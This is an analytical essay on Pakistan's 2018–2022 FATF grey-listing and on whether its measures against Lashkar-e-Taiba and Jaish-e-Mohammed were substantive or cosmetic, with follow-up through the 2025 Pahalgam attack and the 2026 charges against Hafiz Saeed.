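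Charities faced new licensing rules in 2018, when the corporate regulator set tests for who could run a non-profit association, required monthly reports, and provided for revoking licences and winding associations up. The rules were a sensible response to JuD and FIF, which had raised money for years in the name of charity. A large foundation can hire an accountant to write the reports, but a village committee that funds a clinic from donations after Friday prayers may close the clinic, or stay unregistered and hope to avoid scrutiny.

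The extra work for customers and charities came from Pakistan's own laws, so delisting did not remove it. Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of that work.

### What would show that the listing worked?

If the listing led Pakistan to act, its measures should cluster before FATF decisions, match what the FATF asked for, and be absent when the FATF was not pressuring it.

The clustering of measures around FATF meetings proves little, because the FATF meets often. Some measures do look hurried. The central bank, for example, issued new rules for banks and exchange companies about three weeks before the October 2020 decision, which ProPakistani reported under the headline *SBP Unveils New AML Regulations as Pakistan Awaits FATF’s Decision* (2020).

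The content of the measures is better evidence that FATF pressure moved Pakistan. Pakistan passed a law on identity checks by jewellers, which mattered to the FATF but was of little concern to generals, Indian ministers or American diplomats. The prosecutions fit the same pattern. India had spent more than a decade demanding convictions for the Mumbai attack without getting them, but Pakistan brought dozens of terrorist-financing cases after the FATF asked for them.

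The contrast with earlier periods is harder to interpret. Saeed was free to hold rallies in early 2018, when Pakistan was off the list, but he had also been free for much of 2008 to 2015, when the FATF was monitoring Pakistan continuously. In those seven years Pakistan passed laws, as the plan of the time required, but convicted no senior LeT leader of terrorist financing. Being on a list was evidently not enough. The 2018 plan differed because it required prosecutions, and it began when Pakistan had very little money.

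Officials' statements show that the government took the listing seriously, but they are not reliable evidence of its motives. Qureshi had reason to exaggerate the cost, because he was accusing India of causing it. He also had reason to play the listing down, and when the FATF extended it in February 2020, he celebrated India's failure to get Pakistan blacklisted. Yousaf, who covers foreign affairs for The Express Tribune, is blunter than the ministers, writing that Pakistan resisted until it "ran out of options" and that raising the cost forced decision-makers to act against people who had been virtually untouchable. He is well informed, but he relies on the $38 billion estimate and does not name an official who said the government acted for this reason.

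### Pulwama and the air strike

The strongest rival explanation for the measures Pakistan took in early 2019 is fear of war. On 26 February, twelve days after the JeM suicide bombing at Pulwama, Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot. It was the first Indian air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since the 1971 war. Pakistan shot down an Indian jet the next day, captured the pilot and soon returned him.

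Pakistan announced its renewed ban on JuD and FIF between the Pulwama bombing and the air strike, and one day before an FATF decision, so the timing fits a response to either the bombing or FATF pressure. The choice of groups points more to the FATF. JeM had claimed the bombing and was already banned, whereas JuD and FIF belonged to LeT, and the FATF was about to discuss the embarrassing lapse of their earlier ban. The seminary takeovers and wave of arrests in early March fit a response to Pulwama better, because they covered several groups, including JeM, and came about a week after the air strike.

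The two pressures also overlapped. The FATF condemned the bombing at its February meeting, which must have reminded Pakistani officials that another attack could damage their case with the FATF. But the crisis with India had eased by the summer of 2019, so it cannot easily explain why the courts convicted Saeed, Lakhvi and Mir one, two and three years after it.

### The IMF programme

Pakistan needed IMF money more urgently than it needed to leave the grey list. The IMF's board approved a loan of about $6 billion on 3 July 2019, the same day the Punjab police opened their cases against Saeed and his aides. The Basel Institute on Governance says leaving the grey list was among the IMF's conditions.

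If that is right, the IMF strengthened the FATF's pressure and was hardly a separate cause. A finance minister could dismiss a warning from the FATF alone, but not one attached to the loan that paid for imports. But the condition cannot have been strict. The IMF approved another $1.1 billion in August 2022, while Pakistan was still on the list, and the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank also continued to lend, according to Daily Times. Pakistan probably had to show progress on its FATF plan, but not complete it, to keep receiving money.

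The programme also came too late to explain the February 2018 decree, and the IMF had no special interest in whether Pakistan convicted LeT's commanders. The programme probably mattered mainly because it made Pakistan more afraid of anything that could interrupt the loan, including FATF blacklisting.

### Washington

The United States was pressing Pakistan in several ways at once. It suspended military aid, stopped paying Pakistan from the Coalition Support Fund (which reimburses allies for military and counter-terrorism work), and in April 2018 sanctioned the Milli Muslim League and seven of its officials, according to Law360. ISAS (2018), a research institute in Singapore, quotes newspaper commentators who argued that the listing "should not be looked at in isolation" from relations with Washington.

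In 2018, FATF pressure and direct American pressure are nearly impossible to separate. They diverged from 2019, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help in negotiating with the Taliban. Trump received Imran Khan at the White House, and American criticism softened. Pakistan could have eased off then if it had been responding mainly to Washington, but it obtained most of its important convictions between 2020 and 2022. The United States still had influence because it could help block Pakistan's removal from the list, but by then it exerted that influence largely through the FATF.

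### The army's own reasons

Pakistan's army controls policy towards India and Kashmir, and no civilian government could have jailed LeT's leaders against the army's wishes. This was already clear before the listing. Yousaf recalls the Dawn Leaks affair of October 2016 (he dates it to 2015), when the newspaper Dawn reported that civilian leaders had warned the military that Pakistan faced isolation unless it acted against militant groups. The military was furious about the leak, and Saeed continued to operate.

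The generals may have changed their minds for their own reasons. After the air strike they had evidence that a militant attack could start a war at a time the militants chose. They wanted Chinese investment and an economy that could support their budget, and in February 2021 they renewed a ceasefire with India along the Line of Control in Kashmir. All of this would have been a reason to restrain LeT even without the FATF.

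But the army could have restrained LeT without trials, by putting Saeed under house arrest, as the state had done before, and telling his commanders to stay at home. It did not need to let courts confiscate the group's mosques or convict Mir, whom Pakistan had said was dead. The FATF's demands explain those steps much better than a wish for calm on the border does. The army also took up the FATF work itself. In June 2022 its chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, credited a cell at army headquarters with steering the national effort. *Pakistan Exits FATF Grey List*, published by ISSRA, the research arm of the armed forces' National Defence University, says that the listing had a "significant" impact on a struggling economy and also gave Pakistan an opportunity to strengthen its laws.

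The generals have not published their deliberations, so it is impossible to say how much each consideration mattered to them. Most likely, several pressures made them willing to restrain LeT, and the FATF determined what form the restraint took and kept it going after the other pressures had eased.

### Did only the black list frighten Pakistan?

Husain Haqqani, a former Pakistani ambassador to Washington, argued in The Print in early 2020 that the grey list did not worry Pakistan much. In *FAFT's Grey List Suits Pakistan's Jihadi Ambitions*, he wrote that Pakistan "seems to be striving to do just enough to avoid the black list". He expected it to complete the technical tasks, keep the militant groups it valued, and eventually get off the grey list because the FATF finds it hard to keep a country there forever. Officials, he wrote, had been working through such checklists since the Americans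 first warned them about militant groups in 1992.

Much of the evidence about costs supports him. Pakistan kept selling bonds, receiving loans and collecting remittances while on the grey list. The black list would have been far worse. U4 Anti-Corruption Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* calls blacklisting the most severe consequence of grey-listing, because only the black list brings mandated sanctions. Some Pakistanis were defiant even about blacklisting. Ahmed and Chohan wrote in *The faulty logic of FATF (Part I)* that it "would not be fatal", although they expected it to hurt banks, remittances, charities and talks with the IMF.

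Pakistan also made its fastest progress just after the FATF's explicit threat in October 2019. Haqqani concedes that Pakistan had done more to comply than ever before, "possibly" because of that threat.

Haqqani's argument fits the later years less well. From October 2020 the FATF stopped threatening Pakistan in its statements, and Pakistan had enough friends to make blacklisting very unlikely. Pakistan still finished the most difficult items, and accepted a second plan and completed it early, though on his theory it should have done as little as possible. In the spring of 2022, with one item outstanding in each plan, it could probably have stayed on the grey list, as other countries have with much more unfinished, but its courts convicted Mir.

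Officials may still have privately feared the black list, since a coalition that held in 2020 might not hold in 2023. But it seems more likely that they also wanted to get off the grey list, whether for the money, for their standing abroad or to deny India a victory. Pakistan's foreign reserves were falling quickly in the spring of 2022, so removal was probably worth more to the government than it had been when Haqqani was writing.

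## Were the changes substantive or cosmetic?

By October 2022 Pakistan had better financial laws and had put LeT's best-known leaders in prison. But LeT and JeM still existed, and LeT was reportedly still sending trained men to fight in Kashmir.

Pakistan changed its laws a great deal but did much less to reduce the militant groups' ability to fight. People who called the changes substantive or cosmetic were often judging different things. A bank regulator would look at laws and institutions, and an investigator at whether money still reached the groups. The families of people killed in Mumbai had more reason to care whether the groups' leaders were free. An Indian soldier in Kashmir would care most about whether the groups could still attack and whether Pakistan's army would let them.

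### Laws and institutions

Hardly anyone disputes that Pakistan's laws improved. The APG had raised several of Pakistan's technical grades, and on the day of the delisting the country's foreign ministry claimed "strategic improvements" in laws and procedures. FATF president T. Raja Kumar said the visiting team had verified that the reforms were in place, according to Dawn. He also told reporters that Pakistan still had work to do, Daily Times reported.

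Critics object to how Pakistan used the laws. In August 2020 it imposed travel bans and asset freezes on about 88 people, including Abdul Ghani Baradar, the Afghan Taliban's deputy political head. Richchariya points out that Baradar kept travelling between Doha, Pakistan and Iran. This shows that Pakistan could issue a sanctions order without enforcing it. But the example is limited as evidence, because Baradar was taking part in peace talks that Washington supported, and few governments wanted to stop him.

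Vaishali Basu, a former consultant to India's National Security Council Secretariat, found a similar problem with Pakistan's own watch list. She writes in The Wire's *How Pakistan's Unregulated Economy Feeds the Criminal Terror Nexus* that the counter-terrorism authority cut the list from 7,600 names to 6,600 without explaining why. Some of the people removed may have died or won their cases in court, but outsiders could not tell.

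Other measures had more obvious effects. In September 2020 the government announced that it had frozen 964 properties belonging to JuD, JeM and other banned groups, according to Haqqani in *Pakistan Remains in the UN Terror Financing Grey Zone*. Police and prosecutors used the terrorist-financing law far more than before, at least against JuD. Basu cites the APG's evaluation, which found only 49 convictions in Punjab and nine elsewhere in the country. Police in Punjab later opened dozens of cases against JuD's leaders alone.

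The institutions therefore worked when the state wanted them to. The new laws made it easier to act against the groups, but did not make governments willing to do so.

### Did money still reach the groups?

Antonio Giustozzi of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, contacted members of LeT and JeM in October 2022, the month of the delisting. His commentary, *Pakistan Escapes the FATF Grey List*, is one of the few accounts of that period to draw on sources inside the groups.

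Several sources in LeT said Pakistan had completely cut its funding of the group in April 2022. JeM's funding had fallen but not stopped. Three LeT members also said that nobody had ever impeded LeT's fundraising through its charities, or recruitment by either group.

If the date is right, it is embarrassing for the FATF. By June 2021 it had accepted Pakistan's work on freezing the assets of UN-designated groups and denying them funds, but on this account the Pakistani state kept paying one of those groups for another ten months.

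The claim about charities is hard to take literally after three years of takeovers and prosecutions. LeT's members may have meant that people they knew were still collecting money, perhaps in cash or under another name. That is much more plausible, and it would still mean that the takeovers had not cut off the group's income.

American officials reached a similar conclusion. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2022* says that several terrorist organisations, including UN-listed ones, were raising money in Pakistan that year through public fundraising, crime and the abuse of non-profit organisations. The groups moved the money through banks, hawala dealers and bulk cash smuggling. The United States had joined the consensus to take Pakistan off the grey list, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. But the passage does not name the groups, and it repeats the *Country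 Report on Terrorism 2021* almost word for word, so it may be an old judgement that nobody had seen reason to change.

Giustozzi's account also has weaknesses. It rests on a handful of unnamed members, gives no amounts and does not explain how the state's money reached them. A trainer may know that his pay has stopped without knowing who stopped it. The members may also have exaggerated the group's independence to protect the army, or its anger to frighten the army into resuming payments. But some of what they said went against these interests, since militants who wanted to protect the army would be unlikely to volunteer that it had been paying them, and those who wanted to look strong would not admit that morale was low.

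### The leaders in prison

Hafiz Saeed, while in prison, could still meet his men and communicate with any member of LeT, according to Giustozzi's sources. If so, he could no longer hold rallies or move freely, but he could still run the organisation.

Hafiz Saeed's imprisonment was still very different from his earlier detentions. His house arrest in 2017 lasted about ten months, whereas by October 2022 he had been in custody for more than three years. LeT members said he was upset, partly because he had expected to be released soon after his arrest. One of the group's military trainers asked Giustozzi how LeT could stay on good terms with a government that had jailed Lakhvi, Mir "and others and others".

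### Masood Azhar and JeM

Pakistan treated JeM much more gently. It never arrested Masood Azhar during the listing, even after the Pulwama bombing. Free Press Journal reported that Pakistan later claimed he had crossed into Afghanistan in May 2019, the month the UN designated him, and had been at large since.

Pakistan did take some legal steps against Masood Azhar. In January 2021, an anti-terrorism court in Gujranwala issued a warrant for his arrest in a terrorist-financing case (JURIST, *Pakistan anti-terrorism court issues arrest warrant against terrorist Masood Azhar*, 2021). The US State Department says Pakistan "successfully prosecuted" him and Abdul Rauf Azhar, another JeM leader, in absentia that September, but does not mention a sentence.

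In January 2022 Pakistan wrote to the Taliban government about Masood Azhar, the leader of Jaish-e-Mohammed (JeM). But JeM continued to hold public events honouring militants killed in Kashmir. ThePrint obtained video of one near Rawalakot, in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, where fighters shot into the air in front of the group's regional chief.

Pakistan tried again in September with a one-page letter asking Kabul to "locate, report and arrest" Azhar, an unnamed official told The News. The Taliban denied that he was in Afghanistan, The Wire reported on 14 September. Business Recorder reported that the request came days after the FATF's inspectors had left Pakistan, and that the foreign ministry's spokesman would not comment on it.

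JeM members gave Giustozzi a different version. They said someone had advised Azhar to spend as much time as possible in Afghanistan before the court issued its warrant. He had since visited Pakistan repeatedly, they said, and the army knew where he was. The army had also asked him to move as many of his active members and bases as he could to Afghanistan, to make JeM less visible in Pakistan.

Both accounts place Azhar in Afghanistan at least some of the time, but they disagree about whether Pakistan wanted to catch him. Pakistan's denials carry less weight because officials had earlier claimed that Mir was dead. The FATF knew that Azhar was missing and delisted Pakistan without an arrest. According to Free Press Journal, it had asked the APG to review Pakistan's efforts to arrest him.

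The funding also followed a different timetable. Two JeM members told Giustozzi that Pakistan's intelligence agencies stopped funding their group for about two years after Pulwama and resumed in 2021. The FATF was pressing Pakistan throughout that period, so its pressure cannot have been enough to prevent the funding from resuming. The suspension is more consistent with fear of another Indian air strike. LeT, by contrast, reportedly lost its funding two months before the FATF's finding of June 2022. If the members are right about both dates, the army restrained each group when that group was causing it the most trouble.

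The difference may have other causes. The Mumbai attack killed several Western citizens, so Western governments had their own reasons to demand that Pakistan prosecute LeT's leaders. JeM's best-known recent victims were Indian paramilitary police. A JeM source estimated that 50 to 70 members had defected to Islamic State during the crackdown after Pulwama, so the army may also have worried about pushing the group too far.

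### Violence and infiltration in Kashmir

Giustozzi's sources in both groups said Pakistani authorities had ordered them to avoid major attacks on Indian forces in Kashmir. LeT was still sending in about ten highly trained fighters a month, probably to replace men it had lost. The orders therefore seem to have limited the fighting without ending it.

Indian statistics show a large fall in infiltration. Lokmat Times gives the Ministry of Home Affairs' count of attempts to cross into Indian-administered Kashmir. The ministry also estimates "net infiltration", which appears to mean the number who got through. Its *Cross Border Infiltration in J&K* (2022) gives figures up to 2021, and Security Risks reports a later answer to parliament that covers 2022. Firstpost's *Jammu and Kashmir* gives the number of incidents, and South Asia Terrorism Portal gives the number of militants killed.

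| Year | Infiltration attempts | Estimated net infiltration | Terrorist incidents | Militants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 419 | 136 | – | 220 |
| 2018 | 328 | 143 | 417 | 271 |
| 2019 | 216 | 138 | 255 | 163 |
| 2020 | 99 | 51 | 244 | 232 |
| 2021 | 73 (to November) | 34 | 229 | 193 |
| 2022 | – | 14 | – | 193 |

These figures come from the Indian government, which wanted to show that its policy in Kashmir was working. Greater Kashmir's *J&K witnessed 280 terrorism-related incidents in 3 years* reports later official figures of 129 incidents for 2021, instead of 229, and 125 for 2022. The ministry must have changed what it counted, so the later figure for 2022 cannot be used to extend the older series. On either count, incidents fell only slightly after 2019.

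The fall in infiltration is too large to dismiss as a change of definition, but its timing is not clear evidence that the FATF caused it. Attempts were already falling between 2017 and 2018, and Pakistan was on the grey list for only half of 2018. Net infiltration stayed level until 2019, then fell by almost two-thirds in 2020. By then the FATF had threatened Pakistan with further action. But 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, and India had sent more troops to Kashmir and cut off communications there after ending the region's special constitutional status in August 2019.

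The number of militants killed in 2022 was the same as in 2021 and higher than in 2019. This is unsurprising because many militants in Kashmir were local recruits who never had to cross the frontier. New groups with secular-sounding names also claimed many of the attacks, and India regards the most prominent, The Resistance Front, as an offshoot of LeT. This made it hard to know which attacks Pakistan could have prevented by giving orders to LeT.

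The official infiltration figures are also hard to reconcile with Giustozzi's. Ten LeT fighters a month would be 120 a year, but the ministry estimated that only 14 people from all groups got through in 2022. Ten a month may have been a recent peak, or Indian troops may have stopped most of them at the frontier. But South Asia Terrorism Portal counted at least 56 Pakistanis among the militants killed that year. Some had presumably crossed earlier, and others died while crossing. Even so, the ministry's estimate looks low, and the members' figure may be too high.

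No attack in Kashmir between Pulwama and the delisting was as deadly as Pulwama itself. This fits the reported order to avoid major attacks, though smaller ones continued. On 11 August 2022, less than three weeks before the FATF's inspectors arrived, militants attacked an army post at Pargal, in Rajouri district, and killed four soldiers.

### The ceasefire of 2021

The ceasefire that India and Pakistan renewed in February 2021 makes it harder to credit the FATF with the calm. According to *The 2021 India-Pakistan Ceasefire* (Clary 2024), India recorded 380 ceasefire violations along the frontier in Kashmir in January 2021, none in March, and only one in all of 2022.

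Pakistani troops had often fired across the Line of Control to cover or distract from infiltrators, according to South Asia Terrorism Portal. In mid-2021 India's army chief said that infiltration had stopped since the ceasefire, reducing the number of militants and attacks, Kashmir Observer reported. One of his corps commanders said there had been some attempts, but without adequate supporting fire from Pakistan. By autumn, ThePrint's *Fresh infiltrations from Pakistan testing LoC ceasefire* described new attempts.

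The 2021 ceasefire cannot explain the sharpest fall in infiltration, which came in 2020. Fewer infiltrators crossed that year even though they had more covering fire than ever, with India counting 5,133 violations, the most on record. But the ceasefire may well explain why the numbers kept falling in 2021 and 2022.

Clary attributes the ceasefire mainly to the interests of the two armies. India needed troops for its frontier with China after the deadly clashes in 2020. General Bajwa believed that Pakistan's economy needed better relations with India, and he persuaded his fellow officers to go along with him.

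Bajwa also privately told India that he wanted to work towards "a 20-year or so moratorium" on violence in Kashmir. This would have been a big change, but an army can suspend violence for years without disbanding the groups it might later use.

An earlier period of quiet in Kashmir had been a very poor measure of LeT's abilities. The Indian and Pakistani armies agreed on a ceasefire in November 2003 that largely held for almost a decade, and deaths in Indian-administered Kashmir fell to their lowest level since the insurgency began in the late 1980s. LeT attacked Mumbai in the middle of that period, in November 2008.

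### The case that it was cosmetic

Harsha Kakar, a retired Indian major general, called the changes "cosmetic" in *Pakistan and FATF* (2022). Husain Haqqani had made much the same argument in 2020, writing that Pakistan's compliance was "largely technical" and that terrorist leaders passed through a "revolving door" of arrest and release timed to avoid sanctions.

In The Print, Haqqani predicted that a court could easily overturn Saeed's first conviction once Pakistan was off the grey list. Pakistan's record gave him good reason to think so. After Harkat-ul-Ansar kidnapped an American tourist, Pakistan banned the group but let it return as Harkat-ul-Mujahideen. LeT had survived its own ban in much the same way, by operating through JuD.

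Saeed had been repeatedly detained and released in the past, but by October 2022 he had not been released again, and the courts had added more convictions. This does not refute Haqqani, because he was predicting what would happen after the delisting. The Lahore High Court had already acquitted some of Saeed's associates in the ambulance case, but for sound legal reasons.

Renaming banned groups had also become riskier. Abdul Basit, a researcher in Singapore, told the South China Morning Post (*Will Pakistan's Taliban ties blunt its crackdown on anti-India jihadists?*) that such "old tricks" were unlikely to work now that Pakistan feared another major attack could start a limited war with India.

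Richchariya argues instead that Pakistan enforced its laws selectively, pursuing groups that attacked Pakistan while protecting those it considered useful "assets", including LeT. Pakistan convicted Lakhvi just before she wrote in early 2021 and later convicted Mir, so its protection of LeT was not absolute. Her point still holds for JeM, whose leader stayed free and whose funding reportedly resumed that same year.

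Basu warned in February 2020 that people might mistake a temporary lull in violence for real action against terrorism. She wrote that LeT had reduced its activities to maintain deniability, because the army did not want a confrontation with India at the time. Her view would be hard to disprove, since she would treat both attacks and their absence as signs of the army's control. But her specific claim that the army had approved a pause agrees with what LeT's members later told Giustozzi and with Bajwa's idea of a moratorium.

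### The case for real change

Pakistani officials said the change was permanent. After the FATF's finding in June 2022, reporters asked Hina Rabbani Khar, the minister who led Pakistan's delegation, whether the groups would reappear after a short pause, as they had before. "The lesson learnt is never again," she replied, adding that this was for Pakistan's own sake. Her statement is weak evidence because she could hardly have said anything else four months before the delisting vote, and because she could not make commitments on the army's behalf.

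The FATF's finding carries more weight, since its members included India, which had strong reason to object. But the FATF did not find that Pakistan had dismantled LeT or JeM, and had not asked it to. Pakistan had set that goal itself in its 2015 counter-terrorism plan. The US State Department saw only "meager progress" toward it in 2021 and found it still unmet in 2022.

Giustozzi suspects that politics also helped Pakistan get delisted. He thinks Pakistan probably earned American goodwill by helping US drones reach Afghanistan, where one killed the al-Qaida leader Ayman al-Zawahiri on 31 July 2022. Neither government has admitted that Pakistan helped. The FATF had already found both action plans substantially complete six weeks before the strike, so goodwill from the strike could only have helped with the final decision.

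The groups' own resentment is the best evidence that Pakistan's changes were substantive. LeT members told Giustozzi that relations with the authorities were poor, and one threatened that the crackdown could "destroy Pakistan". By September 2022 two LeT commanders had taken their men to Islamic State, a few dozen fighters in all, according to sources in Islamic State. Fighters would be unlikely to defect over a crackdown that their own leaders had agreed to for show.

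They might do so if nobody had told them it was a show. The trainer also claimed that LeT had broken off relations with the army and now operated independently. Giustozzi writes that Saeed and the army could have agreed on that story because it suited the army to have no apparent links to LeT. But such an agreement would explain only the claim of independence. Saeed's imprisonment would still be real, and it is hard to see why the army would choose to lose trained fighters to Islamic State, which was killing Pakistanis.

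Two American-based analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post took a middle position. Asfandyar Mir, of the US Institute of Peace, called Pakistan's response "meaningful" compared with the past, but said "I don't think we are there yet" on whether Pakistan had given up its basic preference for using militants in foreign policy. Amira Jadoon, of the US Military Academy, said the arrests were "visible" measures that seemed to constrain the groups, but that she had yet to see a strategy to disband them. Giustozzi's interviews, a few months later, support both judgements.

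### Could the FATF have detected a reserve?

Suppose Pakistan's army had decided to keep LeT in reserve. It would forbid large attacks, let the courts jail the famous leaders, and pay a smaller number of trainers and fighters to stay ready. An intelligence officer could pay a commander in cash from a secret budget, so no bank would see a suspicious transaction and no charity would have to account for a donation. Police investigating terrorist financing would have little chance of arresting the officer.

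The FATF's reviewers had no means of auditing an intelligence agency, so they could not learn from Pakistan's reports or a site visit whether the agency was still paying militant groups. Pakistan could even have completed every action item honestly while such payments continued, if the officials who prepared the files did not know about them. Haqqani wrote in 2020 that the FATF checks technical criteria and does not judge a government's intentions from its record.

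The FATF's standards were designed mainly for states that fail to stop private people from funding terrorists. The FATF was slow to address states that fund terrorists themselves. According to an agency report in LatestLY, it first introduced the concept of state-sponsored terrorism in its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025), almost three years after it removed Pakistan from the grey list. India had already named Pakistani state sponsorship as a risk in its own 2022 assessment.

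Some signs that militants were being held in reserve were visible without access to secret budgets. Azhar, JeM's founder, was free, and a news site obtained video of the group's fighters firing guns at a public ceremony. The FATF had the authority to ask about such things, and it did ask about Azhar. It could have decided that an action plan about senior leaders was incomplete while he was missing, but it accepted Pakistan's efforts to find him. Its limited view of the army's intentions was therefore only part of the problem.

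Other signs of substantive change were outside FATF's remit. A militant group may carry out no major attacks for years because it has disbanded or because it is under orders to wait. To tell which, one would need to know whether its training camps were still open and young men were still joining, which intelligence agencies try to find out but financial evaluators do not. The LeT members who spoke to Giustozzi said recruitment had never stopped.

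If Giustozzi's sources were right, by October 2022 LeT had lost its state funding, several of its leaders and a few dozen fighters, and its trainers were demoralised. Even if the army had wanted only to satisfy the FATF and keep LeT for later, the group was now weaker. But LeT could still send ten trained men a month towards Kashmir, and the army could restore its funding whenever it chose, as it reportedly had for JeM.

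## Did the restraint outlast the monitoring?

For two and a half years after Pakistan left the grey list, no attack in Kashmir killed nearly as many people as the one at Pulwama. Then, on 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, a tourist resort in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed an offshoot of LeT and bombed Pakistan two weeks later.

The attack is the most serious evidence that Pakistan's restraint of LeT did not last. Some restraint did survive. Hafiz Saeed, for example, appears to have stayed in prison. But Pakistan was still under pressure after the delisting. Any FATF member could nominate it again, its government still depended on IMF loans, and from May 2025 it had reason to fear more Indian air strikes.

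### What the APG still checks

Pakistan stopped reporting to the FATF's Joint Group when it left the list, but it kept reporting to the APG. In the summer of 2022 the APG had raised several more of Pakistan's technical grades. According to FATF, Pakistan was by then compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the 40 Recommendations, up from ten in 2019. It remained in "enhanced follow-up", which APG (2022) lists between regular and expedited follow-up. Dawn reported that the APG kept it there until it made progress on the last two Recommendations. One of these covers freezing and confiscating assets at another country's request, on which Pakistan had risen only from non-compliant to partially compliant.

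This kind of follow-up mostly examines legal detail. The 2022 report, for example, considers whether Pakistan's law ministry had the power to oversee the bar councils that supervise lawyers. A reviewer could answer that without finding out whether an LeT commander was collecting money in Lahore. The APG's effectiveness grades are still based on what its assessors found in Pakistan in October 2018, and they will stand until the next full evaluation.

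After October 2022, neither the FATF nor the APG was publicly grading whether Pakistan prosecuted senior militants, the task that had taken it longest. At the delisting, the FATF's president, T. Raja Kumar, said that Pakistan had "largely addressed" all of the items, without claiming that the work was perfect, according to Dawn's *Whitelisted — what next?*.

### The "warning" of October 2025

Three years later, Indian media reported that the FATF had singled Pakistan out. News On AIR (2025), the news service of India's state broadcaster, said the FATF had warned Pakistan that leaving the grey list did not make it immune to money laundering and terrorist financing. The Week's *FATF warns Pakistan* (2025) had much the same claim in its headline.

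The reports were about a press conference by Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then the FATF's president. According to The Tribune, she urged every country, "including those who have been delisted", to keep preventing and deterring crime. The reporters mention Pakistan, but they don't quote her naming it. A journalist may have asked her about Pakistan, but her answer applied to every country that had left the list. She also had an obvious reason to discuss such countries that day. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa had just come off the list, according to a passage near the end of Sakshi Post's *FATF warns Pakistan, says exit from 'greylist' not gives it immunity*, a reprint of an Indian agency report.

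The same articles reported that Pakistan had been "under follow-up" through the APG. That follow-up resulted from the 2019 evaluation and began before the delisting, though readers could easily mistake it for renewed monitoring. Madrazo's quoted remarks contain no finding that Pakistan had slipped back.

### Are the leaders still in prison?

The best public evidence on Saeed comes from the UN Security Council's sanctions committee, which by January 2024 recorded him as in Pakistani custody, serving 78 years for seven terrorist-financing convictions. Pakistani courts had convicted him in seven cases by April 2022, so it seems no court had overturned any of those verdicts in the meantime.

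Saeed's 78 years is another total of overlapping terms. He could finish his sentences around April 2027 if they all run concurrently, as the five-year terms of April 2022 reportedly do, but he could die in prison if some run consecutively. Pakistan has an interest in leaving this vague, because the large total reassures foreign governments while the prospect of a shorter stay in prison reassures his followers.

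More recently, even Indian sources acknowledged before the October 2026 plenary that Pakistan had taken some steps against Saeed, according to Hindustan Times' *India set to corner Pakistan on Masood Azhar issue at FATF meet* (2026). They would hardly have conceded this if they could show that he was free. But if LeT members were right that he could still meet his men, prison may restrict him less than it would an ordinary prisoner.

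Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi could be free by now even if no court reversed his conviction, because his sentence would have expired in January 2026, or earlier if he earned remission. It is unclear whether he has left prison. The unfinished Mumbai case would not necessarily have kept him there, since he had been on bail in that case before.

Even less is known about Sajid Mir. His 15-year sentence would last until 2037 if he served all of it, but it too may be made up of shorter terms that run concurrently. He planned to appeal, and Pakistan does not appear to have announced a result. Pakistan tried him in secret after claiming he was dead, so its silence is poor evidence that he is still in prison.

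### Pahalgam

The gunmen at Pahalgam attacked visitors in a meadow. The dead included a local man who hired out ponies (DNA India, 2026). The Resistance Front (TRF), which India regards as an offshoot of LeT, claimed the attack but withdrew the claim a few days later, saying hackers had posted it. In July 2025 the United States designated TRF a terrorist organisation and described it as a front for LeT.

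Pakistan denied any involvement. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif offered to take part in a neutral investigation, but India did not accept the offer. The foreign ministry later said that LeT was defunct and that Pakistan had dismantled it. That claim is difficult to believe, because LeT members were describing their recruitment and monthly departures for Kashmir only two and a half years before the attack.

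More than a year later, on 6 July 2026, India's National Investigation Agency, the federal police force for terrorism cases, charged Saeed over Pahalgam both personally and as the head of LeT and TRF. According to DNA India, the agency claims that the plot originated in Pakistan and that Saeed planned the operation, directed the attackers and monitored the attack as it happened.

If this is true, Pakistan's most celebrated conviction did not even remove Saeed from command. A prisoner who can receive visitors could approve an attack, but to monitor one as it unfolded he would need a telephone and guards who let him use it. But the charges are untested, and Saeed is unlikely ever to appear before the court in Jammu. Prosecutors also have a reason to charge the group's founder even when their evidence against his subordinates is stronger, because his name carries the most weight abroad.

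Even if LeT was responsible for the Pahalgam attack, it would still be unclear what Pakistan's army knew. The army may have lifted its reported order against major attacks, or LeT may have disobeyed it. The LeT trainer's claim in 2022 that the group had broken with the army looked like a convenient story at the time, but it deserves a little more weight after Pahalgam. Either way, Pakistan had left LeT able to kill on this scale.

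### The strikes of May 2025

On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir in what it called Operation Sindoor. The targets included JuD's headquarters at Muridke and JeM's at Bahawalpur. Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians and hit mosques. The two countries fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

After the strike on Bahawalpur, Masood Azhar said in a statement that ten members of his family had died at the mosque complex there. Punjab's government had announced in February 2019 that it was taking control of that complex. If Azhar's relatives were living there six years later, the province had either handed it back or never really run it.

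Muridke is more ambiguous. Pakistan described the compound as a health and education complex under government control, which is what it should have become under the takeovers. India's choice of the site as a target shows little beyond what Indian intelligence believed about it. India also planned to show the FATF videos from the funerals that allegedly show senior Pakistani military and intelligence officers mourning dead militants, according to Outlook India's *India Likely to Push for Pakistan’s Return to FATF Grey List*, which cites the Times of India. Attending a funeral is not financing terrorism, so the videos do little to prove a breach of the FATF's standards, though they would be better evidence that the army did not regard LeT and JeM as enemies.

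### The FATF's response

In a statement on 16 June 2025 that did not name Pakistan, the FATF condemned the Pahalgam attack and said that such attacks could not happen without money and the means to move it.

The same day, Khawaja Asif, now Pakistan's defence minister, claimed a "significant victory". He said that the FATF's review group had considered Pakistan's progress and decided against returning it to the grey list, and that India and Israel had "relentlessly lobbied" for a relisting, according to Profit's *FATF’s review group opts against grey-listing Pakistan* (2025). Asif had also announced Pakistan's reprieve in February 2018, three days before it fell through. This time no listing followed, but Asif is an interested party. India may have complained about Pakistan without formally nominating it.

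In July the FATF published its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks*, which discussed state sponsorship of terrorism but did not name Pakistan as a sponsor. It used the Pulwama bombing as a case study, because the plotters had bought aluminium powder for the bomb from an online retailer. India welcomed both passages. But the bombing happened in 2019, so it is not evidence about Pakistan's conduct after the delisting.

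### Digital wallets and rebuilt camps

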